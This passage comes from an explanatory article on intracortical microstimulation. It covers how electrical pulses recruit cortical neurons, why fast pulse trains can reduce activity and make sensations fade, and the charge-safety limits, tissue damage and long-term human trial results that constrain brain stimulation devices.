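Although the activated neurons are scattered, a neuron's chance of firing still depends on its distance from the electrode. The most detailed measurements come from Wu, Ardeshirpour and colleagues (2023), in *Amplitude- and frequency-dependent activation of layer II/III neurons by intracortical microstimulation*. They placed electrodes in the somatosensory cortex of anaesthetised mice whose excitatory neurons glow when calcium rises, and stimulated for 10 seconds at a time with 1 to 100 microamperes. Their analysis of distance covers 2,275 activated neurons in six animals.

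Neurons within 100 micrometres of the electrode responded to as little as 10 microamperes. The threshold rose to about 80 microamperes at 800 micrometres, climbing most steeply beyond 400 micrometres. The classical equation matches the thresholds at 100 and 800 micrometres if *I*₀ is about 9 microamperes and *K* about 110. This *K* reflects both neurons that the current fired directly and neurons that fired through synapses during a 10-second train, so it isn't a property of single axons.

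At 20 microamperes, the strongest responses were within 100 micrometres of the electrode. Above 60 microamperes, they were 200 to 300 micrometres away, so a stronger current changed the shape of the activity as well as its size. Many neurons responded more strongly as the current rose to about 60 microamperes, and their responses levelled off above 80. A few kept glowing after the stimulation ended, which the team interpreted as a sign of overstimulation.

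In a September 2026 summary of this research, Kozai rejected the growing-ball picture. He wrote that more current recruits "a wider and different set of cells" instead of more of the same ones, and that current is therefore not a volume knob. The primary papers support his main point, because recruitment follows the axons and not a neat ball of cell bodies. But he overstates the rest. In Histed's experiment, more current filled in the existing pattern, while moving the electrode swapped one set of neurons for another. In Wu's, thresholds rose with distance and individual neurons responded more strongly to more current. People also feel a stronger sensation when the current goes up, so for intensity it works much like a volume knob.

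The scatter matters less for simple content than for specific content. An electrode in one finger's area of the touch map will mostly recruit neurons that respond to touch on that finger, whichever axons lie at the electrode's tip. To convey the texture of cloth, an experimenter would probably have to activate particular neurons among thousands of neighbours. Moving the electrode 10 micrometres can change which neurons respond, and no surgeon can place an electrode that precisely relative to axons that nobody has mapped.

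### What one pulse does in an awake brain

The mice in Histed's and Wu's experiments were anaesthetised, which changes how neurons respond to one another. Yun, Mishler and colleagues (2023), in *Responses of Cortical Neurons to Intracortical Microstimulation in Awake Primates*, stimulated three awake macaques that sat quietly without a task. The animals had Utah arrays in the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand. The researchers sent single pulses through one needle and recorded from the others, following 148 neurons in all.

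Pulses of 5 to 50 microamperes made neurons fire across the whole array, up to 4.5 millimetres from the needle that delivered them. The neurons fired up to 12 milliseconds after the pulse, and those less than a millimetre away fired sooner and more reliably than distant ones. After firing, the neurons usually fell silent, in some cases for 150 milliseconds or longer. Some fell silent without first firing in response to the pulse.

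Intermediate effects were hard to produce, because raising the current by 10 to 20 microamperes was enough to take a typical neuron's chance of spiking from 5% to 95% of its maximum. In 16 of 18 neurons tested, the chance of a spike also varied with the time since the neuron had last fired on its own. Dadarlat, Sun and Stryker (2023) studied the same issue in the visual cortex of five mice with labelled inhibitory neurons. Their title, *Activity-dependent recruitment of inhibition and excitation in the awake mammalian cortex*, indicates that ongoing activity affected recruitment there too. So the matrix *B* is not fixed, and the same pulse could produce a different response a second later.

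Whether one neuron fired on a particular pulse was mostly independent of whether another did. In Yun's data, only about 8% of some 12,400 pairs of neurons showed a significant link, compared with the 5% expected by chance. A repeated pulse therefore activates a somewhat different subset of neurons each time.

Yun's group thinks that most of these neurons were activated through synapses. In the model from Kumaravelu's group, most fired because a spike travelled back along their own axon. Differences in method may partly explain the disagreement. In the monkeys, the pulse obscured the recording for 1.1 to 1.6 milliseconds, when many of the direct spikes near the electrode would have arrived. The model could show these early spikes, but it contained no neurons several millimetres away. A single pulse may well activate nearby neurons directly and more distant ones through synapses.

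Experiments with voltage-sensitive dyes also show a wide spread. Margalit and Slovin (2018), in *Spatio-temporal characteristics of population responses evoked by microstimulation in the barrel cortex*, found that a single pulse set off activity across a few millimetres in anaesthetised rats. These dyes mainly show the summed membrane voltage of many cells and their branches, so the area that lights up includes neurons that received a signal but did not fire.

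This volley followed by silence is very different from natural activity. Cortical neurons usually fire irregularly, and their noise is only weakly correlated. A pulse makes many of them fire within a few milliseconds of each other and then silences them together. In a train at 100 pulses per second, the next pulse comes after 10 milliseconds, when most of the neurons are still silent. Yun's group tested short bursts of two or three pulses and found that a pulse during this silence could still evoke spikes, and also restarted the silence. If longer trains work the same way, the neurons fire mostly in time with the pulses and have little time to fire on their own.

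### Why faster pulses can mean less activity

Most excitatory neurons in the cortex fire at an average of about 8 spikes per second (Hughes and Kozai, 2023, *Dynamic amplitude modulation of microstimulation evokes biomimetic onset and offset transients*). Tests in humans often use 100 pulses per second, a rate few excitatory neurons can sustain.

Wu's group compared rates from 2 to 200 pulses per second in mice and sorted the neurons by how their calcium signal developed over the 10 seconds:

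- **Build-up:** the response in the second half was more than 120% of that in the first. This was common at rates below 10 or 20 per second.
- **Sustained:** the second half was between 80% and 120% of the first. This was most common within 200 micrometres of the electrode.
- **Transient:** the second half was less than 80% of the first. This was common at 50 per second and above, and further from the electrode.

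Transient responses were especially common far from the electrode. More than 200 micrometres away, over 80% of neurons responded transiently once the current was about 10 microamperes above threshold. When the train ended, the calcium signal dropped below its starting level, and it dropped further after stronger currents. The team saw this suppression within about 500 micrometres of the electrode.

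Kozai attributes the decline to inhibition. He writes that inhibitory "brake cells" can follow more than 100 pulses per second, while excitatory "gas cells" stop keeping up near 15 to 20, so a fast pulse train quiets the neurons it was supposed to activate. An earlier post on his newsletter, bioniclab, identifies the brake cells as fast-spiking interneurons, one type of inhibitory cell. It adds that an electrode can hardly inhibit a single neuron directly, but can quiet a network by activating the interneurons in it.

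The clearest human evidence for this comes from Yoon, Silva and colleagues (2026), *High-frequency, high-intensity electrical stimulation selectively activates human fast-spiking interneurons*. They stimulated slices of living cortex that surgeons had removed from people with epilepsy aged 1 to 21. An electrode about 250 micrometres from the recorded cell delivered pulses for 400 milliseconds. Pyramidal cells, the main excitatory type, followed 20 pulses per second reliably. At 50 or 100 per second, they soon began missing pulses and ended up firing no more than they had at 20. Fast-spiking interneurons fired at least once per pulse until the pulses stopped.

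The same experiment also shows the limits of this explanation. When the researchers blocked the main inhibitory receptors with a drug, the pyramidal cells fired somewhat more but still could not keep up with the pulses, so they seem to be limited by their own properties as well as by inhibition. The responses of other types of interneuron faded just as those of the pyramidal cells did, so "inhibitory cells" is too broad a term. The pulses were 500 microamperes, several times what people with penetrating electrodes receive, because Yoon's team was studying the treatment of seizures.

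Evidence from weaker currents applied for longer is similarly suggestive. Hughes, Stieger and colleagues (2025) imaged excitatory and inhibitory neurons in the visual cortex of mice during 30 seconds of microstimulation. According to the abstract of *Spatiotemporal properties of cortical excitatory and inhibitory neuron activation*, inhibitory neurons were more likely to increase their activity as stimulation continued.

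But excitatory neurons still respond above 20 pulses per second. In all but one of Wu's mice, their peak response was largest between 50 and 100 pulses per second. The peak measures how high activity rises, not how long it lasts, so this result is consistent with a strong initial response that then declines. However, *Activation and depression of neural and hemodynamic responses*, a 2024 study of mouse visual cortex, found stronger activation at lower rates, and in Margalit and Slovin's rats, a fast train of pulses evoked a smaller sustained response than a slower one.

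Researchers at the Allen Institute in Seattle applied smoothly oscillating currents within tens of micrometres of single neurons, in tissue from mice and humans. Excitatory neurons synchronised with both slow and fast oscillations, and inhibitory neurons mainly with fast ones. This does not necessarily contradict Kozai's result. A neuron can stay in time with a fast wave while skipping most of its cycles, so the experiment does not show that excitatory neurons can fire 100 times per second. It does show that the shape of the stimulus matters, and that a rule drawn from pulses may not hold for other waveforms.

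When Hughes and colleagues raised the pulse rate in the two men with electrodes in the touch cortex, the sensation became stronger on some electrodes and weaker on others. Neighbouring electrodes tended to behave alike, which suggests that the effect depends on the patch of cortex. A device would therefore need a separate setting for each electrode, and a designer could not predict that setting from the rule about inhibitory and excitatory cells.

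### Sensations that fade within a minute

Kozai also writes that a person under continuous stimulation stops feeling the sensation within about a minute. This traces back to one of the two men, a 28-year-old. Hughes, Flesher and Gaunt (2021), in *Effects of stimulus pulse rate on somatosensory adaptation in the human cortex*, asked him to move a slider as the intensity changed. They began with unbroken trains of 60 microamperes on five electrodes:

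| Pulses per second | Length of train | Median intensity at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 s | unchanged |
| 100 | 15 s | 64% of the start |
| 300 | 5 s | 69% of the start |

At 100 pulses per second, the sensation held steady for about 7 seconds before it weakened. Safety limits capped each pulse train at 15 seconds, so it is unclear how long the sensation at 20 pulses per second would have lasted. The lower rate also has drawbacks, since it tends to feel like tapping or sparkling and produces no sensation on some electrodes.

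To stimulate for longer, the researchers switched a train of 100 pulses per second on and off, with bursts and pauses of equal length. After 60 seconds, the sensation had disappeared in 26 of 30 trials. The one-minute figure comes from ten electrodes in one person, with stimulation that was off half the time. Changing the burst length between 100, 200 and 500 milliseconds made little difference, though the sensation vanished soonest with the longest bursts.

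The sensations faded less when the pauses were longer. When the man received one second of stimulation every six seconds, 50 times in a row, the median intensity fell to 40% of its starting value, but he could still feel every electrode. With pauses of about a minute, it recovered to 75%. Results varied across the seven electrodes tested, with intensity falling below 6% for two and not changing for one.

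The neurons near the electrode still seem to have been able to respond after the fading. On 12 electrodes, the researchers measured the weakest current the man could detect, stimulated for four minutes with 15 seconds on and 15 seconds off, and measured again. This threshold had risen by a median of 1.3 microamperes, which was not significant.

Natural sensations also weaken with time, but Hughes and Kozai point out that they do so gradually, without vanishing, and recover within seconds or minutes. After electrical stimulation, neurons can take up to days to regain their full excitability. For a person holding a cup with a robot hand, a sense of touch that disappears after a minute is a serious defect, because they could no longer feel the cup slip. The loss would be worse for vision, which depends on a steady stream of input.

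Nobody has established why the sensation fades. In an earlier post, Kozai names the recruitment of inhibitory neurons as one mechanism. The mouse experiments support this, since excitatory responses die down over seconds at the same pulse rates that weakened the man's sensation. One human result fits less well. When the researchers repeated the test with one-second trains at 20, 100 and 250 pulses per second, the sensation faded by about the same amount at each rate. If fast pulses cause fading mainly by favouring inhibitory cells, the sensation should have faded less at 20 pulses per second. The test covered only four electrodes, so it can't rule the mechanism out. Other proposals are that potassium accumulates around the neurons until they can no longer fire, or that stimulation uses up energy faster than the tissue can supply it.

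### Can engineers shape the recruitment?

An experimenter who cannot choose individual neurons can still vary where the current flows, the shape of each pulse and how a pulse train changes over time. Researchers have tried all of these, mostly in rodents, and have usually measured neural activity rather than perception.

**Current steering** divides the current between neighbouring electrodes. Some cochlear implants use it to produce pitches between those of two electrodes. In the cortex, two needles 0.4 millimetres apart, each carrying 30 microamperes, produce the same voltage at their midpoint as one needle carrying 60 microamperes produces 0.2 millimetres away. An engineer can adjust each electrode's share of the current to move the edges of the active region or merge two regions.

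Physics limits how precisely electrodes can target neurons. The curvature of the voltage along a straight axon is what excites it. In uniform tissue, the voltage between the electrodes and its curvature in any fixed direction both obey Laplace's equation, so neither can peak in the space between the electrodes. The effect is therefore always strongest at one of the contacts, and no combination of steady currents can single out an isolated spot between them. Real tissue is less uniform and axons bend, so this limit isn't absolute, but it makes focusing current on such a spot unrealistic.

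It is also unclear how finely the current would have to be steered. *Investigating the spatial limits of somatotopic and depth-dependent sensory discrimination stimuli* tested how far apart two stimuli in the touch cortex had to be for rats to tell them apart robustly. A separation of 250 micrometres was enough across the cortex, but it took 800 along a column, from shallower to deeper layers. In simulations with the Kumaravelu group's model, axon sites activated by neighbouring stimuli began to overlap within 8 milliseconds. The difference between the two directions makes sense if neurons in a column respond to similar things, because a shift in depth then changes which neurons fire but not what they represent. Shifting the current by a few tens of micrometres would also activate different neurons, but these results give little reason to expect the animal to notice.

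Asymmetric pulses are meant to change which parts of neurons respond. Bari, Ollerenshaw and colleagues (2013) explain that modelling studies suggest the usual symmetric pulse, with equal negative and positive phases, favours axons and so activates neurons diffusely. One alternative starts with a long, weak phase that makes axons less excitable before a short, strong phase. In theory, cell bodies near the electrode tip would then make up a larger share of what the pulse activates. The pulse that the Pittsburgh group uses in people is also asymmetric, but its strong phase comes first.

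Stieger (2022) found that, at the pulse rates used to restore sensation, different waveform shapes activated different but overlapping populations of excitatory neurons. This gives an experimenter some additional control over *B*. Stieger left the question of whether a person would feel the difference for later work.

**Trains that imitate natural activity** have the best evidence. When something touches the skin or a light comes on, neurons in sensory cortex fire strongly at the start, moderately while the stimulus lasts and strongly again when it ends. A standard train stays at one level. Hughes and Kozai compared fixed trains with trains that were stronger for the first and last 200 milliseconds, using currents of at most 20 microamperes in the visual or touch cortex of 12 anaesthetised mice.

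Varying the current produced clear bursts of activity at the start and end of a train in every recruited neuron, compared with 1% to 5% of them when only the pulse rate varied. Varying the current also reduced the decline in activity, by 14.6% for one-second trains and by 36.1% for 30-second trains. A statistical observer using the neurons' activity could detect the end of a train 1.33 seconds sooner than with a fixed train, but the start only about 0.03 seconds sooner.

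The smaller of the two reductions is more informative because the researchers had matched the one-second trains for total charge, so the timing of the current must have made the difference. The 30-second trains with strong ends delivered less charge overall than the fixed ones, so part of their advantage may have come from stimulating less. In line with this, when the researchers raised the current in the middle of these trains by about 5 microamperes, more neurons responded, but activity also declined more and the burst at the end shrank.

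Some evidence suggests that the approach also helps with perception. Work that Hughes and Kozai cite found that trains of this kind in the touch cortex allowed objects to be identified as well as ordinary trains did, while using less charge, and made levels of intensity easier to distinguish. Such trains reproduce the overall rise and fall of natural activity, but they don't control which neurons take part, because the current still flows through the same axons.

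Shrinking an electrode's contact by itself barely changes how many neurons a pulse activates. Wu's group used contacts of 177 and 703 square micrometres and found no significant difference in the neurons' peak response, though the peak seemed to come at a somewhat lower current with the smaller ones. The voltage 100 micrometres away depends on the current and hardly at all on contact size, because at that distance both contacts act almost like points. If they are round discs, their radii are about 7.5 and 15 micrometres.

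Small contacts are useful mainly because more of them fit into the same tissue. Since a shift of 10 micrometres can recruit different neurons, a dense array would offer many more patterns, at least when the currents are weak enough to keep the active regions apart. An experimenter would still have to find out what each contact does. At the same current, the charge density on the 177-square-micrometre contacts is also four times that on the larger ones, because the current passes through a smaller surface.

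## How much charge can cortex and electrodes withstand?

Safety restricts how small a contact can be and how much current it can deliver. Too much charge can set off irreversible chemical reactions at the metal's surface and make neurons fire until they die. Even without current, the implant injures tissue by tearing blood vessels and provoking the brain's immune cells for as long as it stays in place. These harms depend on different quantities, so a pulse that doesn't damage the metal can still kill neurons.

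### Reactions at the metal surface

Electrons carry current through metal, and ions carry it through tissue. Where the two meet, a layer of ions 0.1 to 1 nanometre thick forms along the metal and works as a capacitor (Vatsyayan and Dayeh, 2022, *A universal model of electrochemical safety limits in vivo for electrophysiological stimulation*). The first phase of a pulse charges this capacitor and the opposite phase discharges it. Some chemical reactions also carry charge across the boundary and run backwards when the current reverses. At higher voltages, irreversible reactions begin. The first of these is usually the electrolysis of water (*Electrochemical and electrophysiological considerations for clinical high channel count neural interfaces*), and engineers call the range of voltages too low to cause it the water window.

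To find an electrode's limit, researchers slowly raise the voltage until the current rises sharply, which marks the edge of the window. They then send increasingly strong current pulses through the electrode and note when the voltage across its surface leaves the window. Longer pulses reach the edge at a lower current because more charge builds up during each phase.

The size of the contact matters because a capacitor's voltage depends on its area. If *c* is the capacitance per unit of area, a charge *Q* on a contact of area *A* produces a voltage of roughly

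*V* = *Q*/(*cA*)

*Q*/*A* is the charge density. A contact with half the diameter has a quarter of the area, so the same pulse produces four times the charge density and about four times the voltage. An engineer then has to reduce the charge or find a material with a larger *c*. Platinum nanorods and the conducting polymer PEDOT tolerate much more current than flat platinum. Many stimulating Utah arrays have tips coated with iridium oxide, which also raises the limit. But a better coating only protects against harmful chemistry, and nearby neurons still receive the same stimulation if the pulse delivers the same current.

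### The Shannon equation

The best-known safety rule dates from 1992, when Shannon fitted a boundary to results from cats. The electrodes were flat platinum discs on the surface of the brain, with areas between 0.01 and 0.5 square centimetres. The rule is

*k* = log₁₀(*D*) + log₁₀(*Q*)

where *D* is the charge density in microcoulombs per square centimetre and *Q* is the charge per phase in microcoulombs. Engineers usually place the boundary between safe and harmful stimulation somewhere between *k* = 1.5 and *k* = 2.0. The two logarithms add up, so the rule limits the product of *D* and *Q*. A large charge is acceptable on a large electrode, and a high density is acceptable if the charge is tiny.

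The common test pulse in people delivers 60 microamperes for 200 microseconds, or 12 nanocoulombs (0.012 microcoulombs). On a contact of 2,000 square micrometres, the charge density is 600 microcoulombs per square centimetre. The logarithms of the density and the charge are 2.78 and −1.92, so their sum, *k*, is about 0.86, far below the boundary.

The table shows what happens to the same pulse on smaller round contacts. It also shows the highest current the equation would allow at the often-used boundary of *k* = 1.85.

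| Diameter | Area | Charge density at 12 nC | *k* | Highest current at *k* = 1.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 µm | 2,000 µm² | 600 µC/cm² | 0.86 | 188 µA |
| 25 µm | 500 µm² | 2,400 µC/cm² | 1.46 | 94 µA |
| 13 µm | 125 µm² | 9,600 µC/cm² | 2.06 | 47 µA |

Each halving of the diameter adds 0.6 to *k* and halves the permitted current. So a contact small enough to exploit the 10-micrometre differences that Histed's group found could not safely deliver the standard pulse. Weaker currents would avoid this problem, but people can seldom feel a few microamperes through a single contact.

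The equation is also a poor fit for electrodes inside the cortex. Even the smallest disc in the cat data had 500 times the area of a 2,000-square-micrometre contact. Shannon offered the rule as a starting point for animal studies and wrote that a fuller model would need to include the pulse rate, the pulse duration and the length of exposure. It is also unclear why the cats' neurons died just beyond the boundary. *Non-clinical and Pre-clinical Testing to Demonstrate Safety of the Barostim Neo Electrode*, a study of an electrode for the carotid artery, describes two theories. The neurons may have been killed by toxic products from dissolving platinum or by the overexcitation of many neurons at once. An iridium oxide coating could shift the boundary considerably if platinum is the cause, but would make little difference if overexcitation is.

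### Neurons that fire too much

For contacts smaller than about 2,000 square micrometres, researchers often use a much stricter limit of 4 nanocoulombs per phase. With a 200-microsecond phase, this limits the current to 20 microamperes. The standard human test pulse is well within the limit set by the Shannon equation but delivers three times the charge allowed by the 4-nanocoulomb limit.

The 4-nanocoulomb limit goes back to a 2010 experiment in which researchers stimulated cats' cortex through fine iridium wires for 8 hours a day over 30 days. At that charge and 50 pulses per second, neurons disappeared within about 150 micrometres of the wire tips. Calling 4 nanocoulombs a safe limit therefore overstates its safety.

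In *Configuring intracortical microelectrode arrays and stimulus parameters to minimize neuron loss*, McCreery, Han and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the effects of charge and charge density. They implanted 15 cats with one array each, with contacts of either 2,000 or 4,000 square micrometres. Eight of the 16 electrodes in each array delivered 2, 4 or 8 nanocoulombs at 50 pulses per second, continuously for 7 hours a day on 20 days. The other eight stayed off, so the researchers could subtract the damage caused by the implant itself. They then counted the neurons around every tip.

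Stimulation at 2 nanocoulombs caused minimal neuron loss, but at 8 nanocoulombs, between 20% and 50% of the neurons within 250 micrometres of the electrode were lost. Inhibitory neurons containing the protein parvalbumin were about as vulnerable as neurons in general. Charge density had no significant effect, as expected if neurons die from firing too much rather than from chemical reactions at the electrode surface. But the density varied only twofold at any given charge, and with 15 arrays the study could have missed a moderate effect.

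Neurons that survive may also become harder to excite. The team placed recording electrodes in the pyramidal tract, a bundle of fibres that runs from the cortex towards the spinal cord, and got usable signals from three cats. After 140 hours of stimulation at 2 nanocoulombs, one cat's response to a test pulse arrived with the same delays as before. The two cats that had received more charge needed a stronger pulse to produce a response.

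Wu and colleagues put the charge needed to restore sensation or movement at 3 to 10 nanocoulombs per phase. A designer who stayed at the 2 nanocoulombs that spared the cats' neurons could hardly make a person feel anything. But a prosthesis for touch would not have to stimulate continuously for seven hours a day, and the length and pattern of exposure seem to greatly affect how much damage stimulation does.

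### Predicting damage from more than two numbers

Li, Frederick and colleagues (2024), in *NeurostimML*, tested the old rules against 47 years of experiments. They collected 387 sets of stimulation settings from 58 studies (385 were used in the analysis) and labelled each as damaging or not, based on what the original researchers saw in the tissue. The two groups were almost equal in size, so guessing would be right about half the time.

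At its best cut-off, the Shannon equation correctly classed settings as safe or damaging 63.9% of the time. Adding two other common limits, 4 nanocoulombs for small contacts and 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre for large ones, raised this only to 64.7%. Most of the errors were dangerous, because the equation with its usual cut-off classed roughly two thirds of the damaging settings as safe.

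The team then trained a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs included the shape of the pulse, the size of the contact, the pulse rate, the hours of stimulation per day and the total daily charge. It correctly classified 88.3% of 77 sets not used in training, missing only one of the 33 damaging sets and mislabelling eight of the 44 harmless ones as damaging. A forest given only charge and charge density reached 79%, so part of the improvement came from drawing a more flexible boundary and part from the extra information.

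The 88.3% probably overstates how well the program would do with a new device. Li and colleagues divided the data at random, so settings from the same experiment could be in both the training and the test set. They then tested the program on 27 sets of settings they had not used before, mostly from newer papers, and it got 85% right. But 22 of the 27 were harmless, so a program that always predicted "harmless" would have scored 81%. The database covers many kinds of nerve tissue, from the cortex to peripheral nerves. The database is good evidence that the Shannon equation is unreliable, but much weaker evidence that any particular pulse is safe in the human cortex.

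### Damage without any current

Even an electrode that never delivers a pulse injures the tissue around it. Wellman, Forrest and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic changes in the structure and function of brain mural cells*, observed this through a microscope in living mice. Inserting a probe can cut small blood vessels, letting in plasma proteins that the vessel walls normally keep out of the brain. Within half an hour, pericytes, cells that wrap around capillaries, had narrowed nearby capillaries. Over the following days, new pericytes appeared and helped form new vessels.

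The brain also treats the probe as a foreign body. Microglia, its resident immune cells, gather along the surface, and support cells, astrocytes, form a scar around it. Wellman's team found a previously unknown group of cells near the probe that carried markers of both pericytes and microglia and helped enclose it. This sheath separates the contact from the neurons it is supposed to reach. *Aberrant accumulation of age- and disease-associated factors following neural probe implantation* reports that normal mice still had fewer neurons within 100 micrometres of a probe after 16 weeks.

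Stimulation may add to this reaction in ways that neuron counts don't measure. In Wellman's mice, pulses of 1 to 3 nanocoulombs changed the calcium level in pericytes, and the change depended on both the current and the pulse rate. These pulses are below the 4-nanocoulomb limit, but they could still affect the blood supply around the electrode. Older studies may have missed such effects. *Effects of central nervous system electrical stimulation on non-neuronal cells* notes that an early study in cats reported no harm to glia, which include microglia and astrocytes, but used stains that might not have shown it.

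In people, the best record of harm from the implant comes from BrainGate, a trial of arrays that record from the cortex. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) summarises its results for 14 participants over a total of about 33 years. The investigators attributed 68 adverse events to the device, six of them serious. About half of the 68 were irritation or other changes of the skin where the connector passes through the scalp. No one developed an infection inside the skull that required hospital treatment or removal of the device.

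### Six months of stimulation in monkeys

Much of the confidence in higher currents comes from *The effects of chronic intracortical microstimulation on neural tissue* (Rajan, Boback and colleagues, 2015). The team implanted two Utah arrays in the touch cortex of each of three macaques and stimulated for four hours a day, five days a week, for six months. Different parts of each array delivered 10, 20 or 100 microamperes at 300 pulses per second, in trains of one or five seconds with pauses between them. The strongest pulses carried 20 nanocoulombs, five times the strict limit. The team calculated that the charge density of these pulses, 1,000 microcoulombs per square centimetre, was still below the level that damages iridium oxide.

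The arrays themselves damaged the cortex, which had shrunk beneath them to about 70% of its normal thickness, with neurons missing from all layers. But a pathologist who didn't know which electrodes had been active found no clear additional damage from stimulation. Only one of the seven stimulation regimes, five-second trains at 20 microamperes with long pauses, was associated with more glial cells than usual around the electrode tips. The 100-microampere regimes had no such increase, which suggests that the difference was due to chance.

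After each session, the researchers also offered the monkeys small, medium and large treats, such as raisins, grapes and apple slices. The monkeys picked them up as skilfully as before. The test is useful because small lesions in the touch cortex can make a monkey clumsy, but it would miss subtler losses of feeling.

The tissue evidence from the six months of stimulation is limited. The team could match 40 tissue samples to stimulated electrodes, but only eight came from electrodes that had delivered 100 microamperes. They counted neurons only for the 20-microampere regimes, in nine stimulated and nine unstimulated samples.

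The monkeys' neurons survived 20 microamperes, but the cats' had not. Rajan and colleagues suggest that pauses in the stimulation helped. In the 2010 cat study, 20 microamperes damaged tissue within 150 micrometres when delivered continuously, but mainly within 60 micrometres when delivered in one-second trains separated by one-second pauses. The monkeys' pulses also started with the positive phase, which excites neurons less effectively, so the neurons may have been safe partly because they fired less. If so, the result may not carry over fully to people, because the pulses used in people start with the negative phase.

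### Ten years of stimulation in people

The longest human record is *Long-term safety and efficacy of intracortical microstimulation in humans*, published by Greenspon, Hobbs and colleagues in July 2026. It followed five people with spinal cord injuries at the University of Pittsburgh and the University of Chicago, who each had two arrays in the hand area of the touch cortex for 2 to 10 years. Together they received 168 million pulses over 27 implant-years, and none had a serious adverse event.

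The sensations stayed on the hand. In 53 cases, or about one in 23,000 stimulation trials, a sensation continued after the current stopped. Most of these lasted less than 10 seconds and the longest about nine and a half minutes, according to Xing and colleagues. None was painful or needed treatment.

The electrodes did become less effective. The current needed to produce a sensation rose by about 3.5 microamperes a year. By the end of the study, 64% of the electrodes still reliably produced sensations, a decrease of about 21%. In the participant with the oldest implant, 60% still worked after ten years. UPMC, the Pittsburgh hospital system, reports that the electrodes deteriorated faster late in the study, so extending the average rate into a second decade would be risky.

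At 3.5 microamperes a year, the detection threshold would rise by 35 microamperes in ten years, adding 7 nanocoulombs per phase. The Pittsburgh system stops at 100 microamperes, so the range between the weakest current a person can feel and the strongest one allowed narrows over time. *Sensitivity to microstimulation of somatosensory cortex distributed over multiple electrodes* (Kim, Callier and colleagues, 2015) describes this range as a basic limitation of microstimulation and proposes spreading the current over several electrodes to make sensations stronger without raising the charge density at any one of them.

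Robert Gaunt, the study's senior author, says the results show that microstimulation can keep working safely for years, and he expects people to use the technology at home eventually. The study does rule out the worst fears about putting currents of this size into human cortex. But 168 million pulses is a smaller dose than it may seem. Xing and colleagues report 623 hours of stimulation in total, an average of less than four minutes per day of implantation. In McCreery's cats, the eight active electrodes of a single array delivered about 200 million pulses in 20 days.

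| Study | Subjects | Charge per phase | Exposure | Neuron loss from stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCreery and colleagues | 15 cats | 2–8 nC | 7 hours a day without pauses, for 20 days | 20–50% near the tips at 8 nC |
| Rajan and colleagues | 3 monkeys | 2–20 nC | 4 hours a day in trains, for six months | none detected |
| Greenspon and colleagues | 5 people | up to 20 nC (system limit) | under 4 minutes a day on average, for 2–10 years | not examined |

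Nobody could count neurons in the living participants, and a loss like the one in the cats might not cause symptoms. At the density of the human temporal sample, a sphere with a radius of 250 micrometres holds about 1,000 neurons. Losing half of them would matter little to a cortex with 16 billion, but the electrode was meant to reach those neurons. The loss would probably raise the stimulation threshold, but so would a thicker scar or a worn electrode.

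Five people are also too few to rule out rare events. If serious events happen at a constant rate, seeing none in 27 implant-years is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one per person every nine years. Xing and colleagues stress that the sessions were intermittent and closely supervised, with fixed limits and stopping rules. In their view, the data do not establish a safe exposure for continuous use or for other parts of the cortex.

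### What happens to the electrodes

Surgeons sometimes remove arrays at the end of a trial, so researchers can examine how years in the brain have changed the metal. For *Quantifying physical degradation alongside recording and stimulation performance of 980 intracortical microelectrodes* (2025), Bjånes, Kellis and colleagues examined eleven arrays under an electron microscope. Ten had spent between 2.6 and 5.8 years in the cortex of three people, and one had never been taken out of its packaging. Six experts scored each electrode for lost metal, cracked insulation and other damage.

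Platinum electrodes generally looked worse the longer they had been implanted. The unused array was almost intact. The three arrays that had delivered stimulation all came from one participant and had iridium oxide tips. Their electrodes were more damaged than platinum ones implanted in the same person for the same time, yet twice as likely to pick up neural activity. Many badly damaged electrodes of both kinds still recorded well. Of 72 iridium oxide electrodes assessed for stimulation, 61 could still produce a sensation at the end.

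About half of the electrodes on these three arrays had no wire and served as a control, alternating with the connected ones in a checkerboard pattern. The connected electrodes had slightly more damage to their insulation and more tissue stuck to them. Their tips were also more often "pockmarked", as if the metal had melted and set again in small beads. But electrodes that had delivered more charge were not more damaged. The researchers suspect that the damage comes mainly from erosion of the silicon core, which begins once fluid gets through the tip's metal and then makes more metal flake off.

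This finding, too, comes from light use. The most heavily used electrodes had delivered up to 8 millicoulombs in total, which takes less than two hours at 12 nanocoulombs per pulse and 100 pulses per second. At that rate, a prosthesis that stimulated through the same electrode for eight hours a day would deliver about four times as much charge every day. The study therefore shows that lightly used electrodes decay mostly from sitting in the brain, but it provides little evidence about a device in constant use.

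### Could thousands of electrodes stimulate at once?

All the limits so far apply to a single electrode. If a thousand electrodes each stay within them, their combined effect can still be dangerous, because neighbouring electrodes activate overlapping sets of neurons. A neuron that fires safely in response to one electrode may fire too often when five others drive it as well. Spreading the current, as Kim's group proposed, protects the metal but doesn't reduce this combined load on the neurons.

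Rajan's team ran into such a problem in monkeys with two arrays each. When too many electrodes delivered current at once, the animals' muscles contracted rhythmically. The researchers therefore activated at most 12 electrodes per array at a time, which capped the combined current at 1.2 milliamperes. The arrays sat next to the motor cortex, so activity may have spread there and caused the visible contractions. In association cortex, excess activity might spread for longer before anyone noticed.

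A thousand electrodes that each delivered 60 microamperes at once would inject 60 milliamperes, 50 times the monkeys' maximum. Staggering the pulses would help somewhat. Each pulse takes 0.7 milliseconds, so at 100 pulses per second, 14 pulses fit one after another into the 10 milliseconds between an electrode's pulses. About 71 electrodes would still have to fire together, with a combined current of more than 4 milliamperes. This might be acceptable if they were farther apart, since the limit depends on how much current and activity a given patch of cortex receives. Much weaker pulses would help more, if the contacts were close enough to the right neurons for such pulses to be useful.

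The human trial cannot show whether that would be safe, because it involved only ten small arrays, all in the touch cortex, which delivered current for minutes a day. A device with thousands of active channels would need its own animal studies, and limits on the total charge per volume of tissue and per day as well as on each pulse. It would also need spare electrodes if a third of them can be expected to fail within a decade.

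Safety, though, is not the main reason people with present-day implants feel only simple sensations. A person can already receive enough current, through enough electrodes, to feel touch on several fingers or see several points of light. If a new material allowed ten times the charge, the sensations could be stronger, but experimenters would still not know which neurons to activate.

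## How well do we know which pattern stands for which content?

A neural code is the correspondence between contents and patterns of activity. It describes which neurons fire, and when, while someone sees a vertical edge, feels a vibration or recognises a friend. Neuroscientists study codes by presenting many stimuli and recording the response to each. With enough recordings, they can build an encoding model, which predicts activity from a stimulus, or a decoder, which infers the stimulus from activity. To write content into cortex, they would also need to know what a person perceives when an electrode imposes a pattern without any stimulus.

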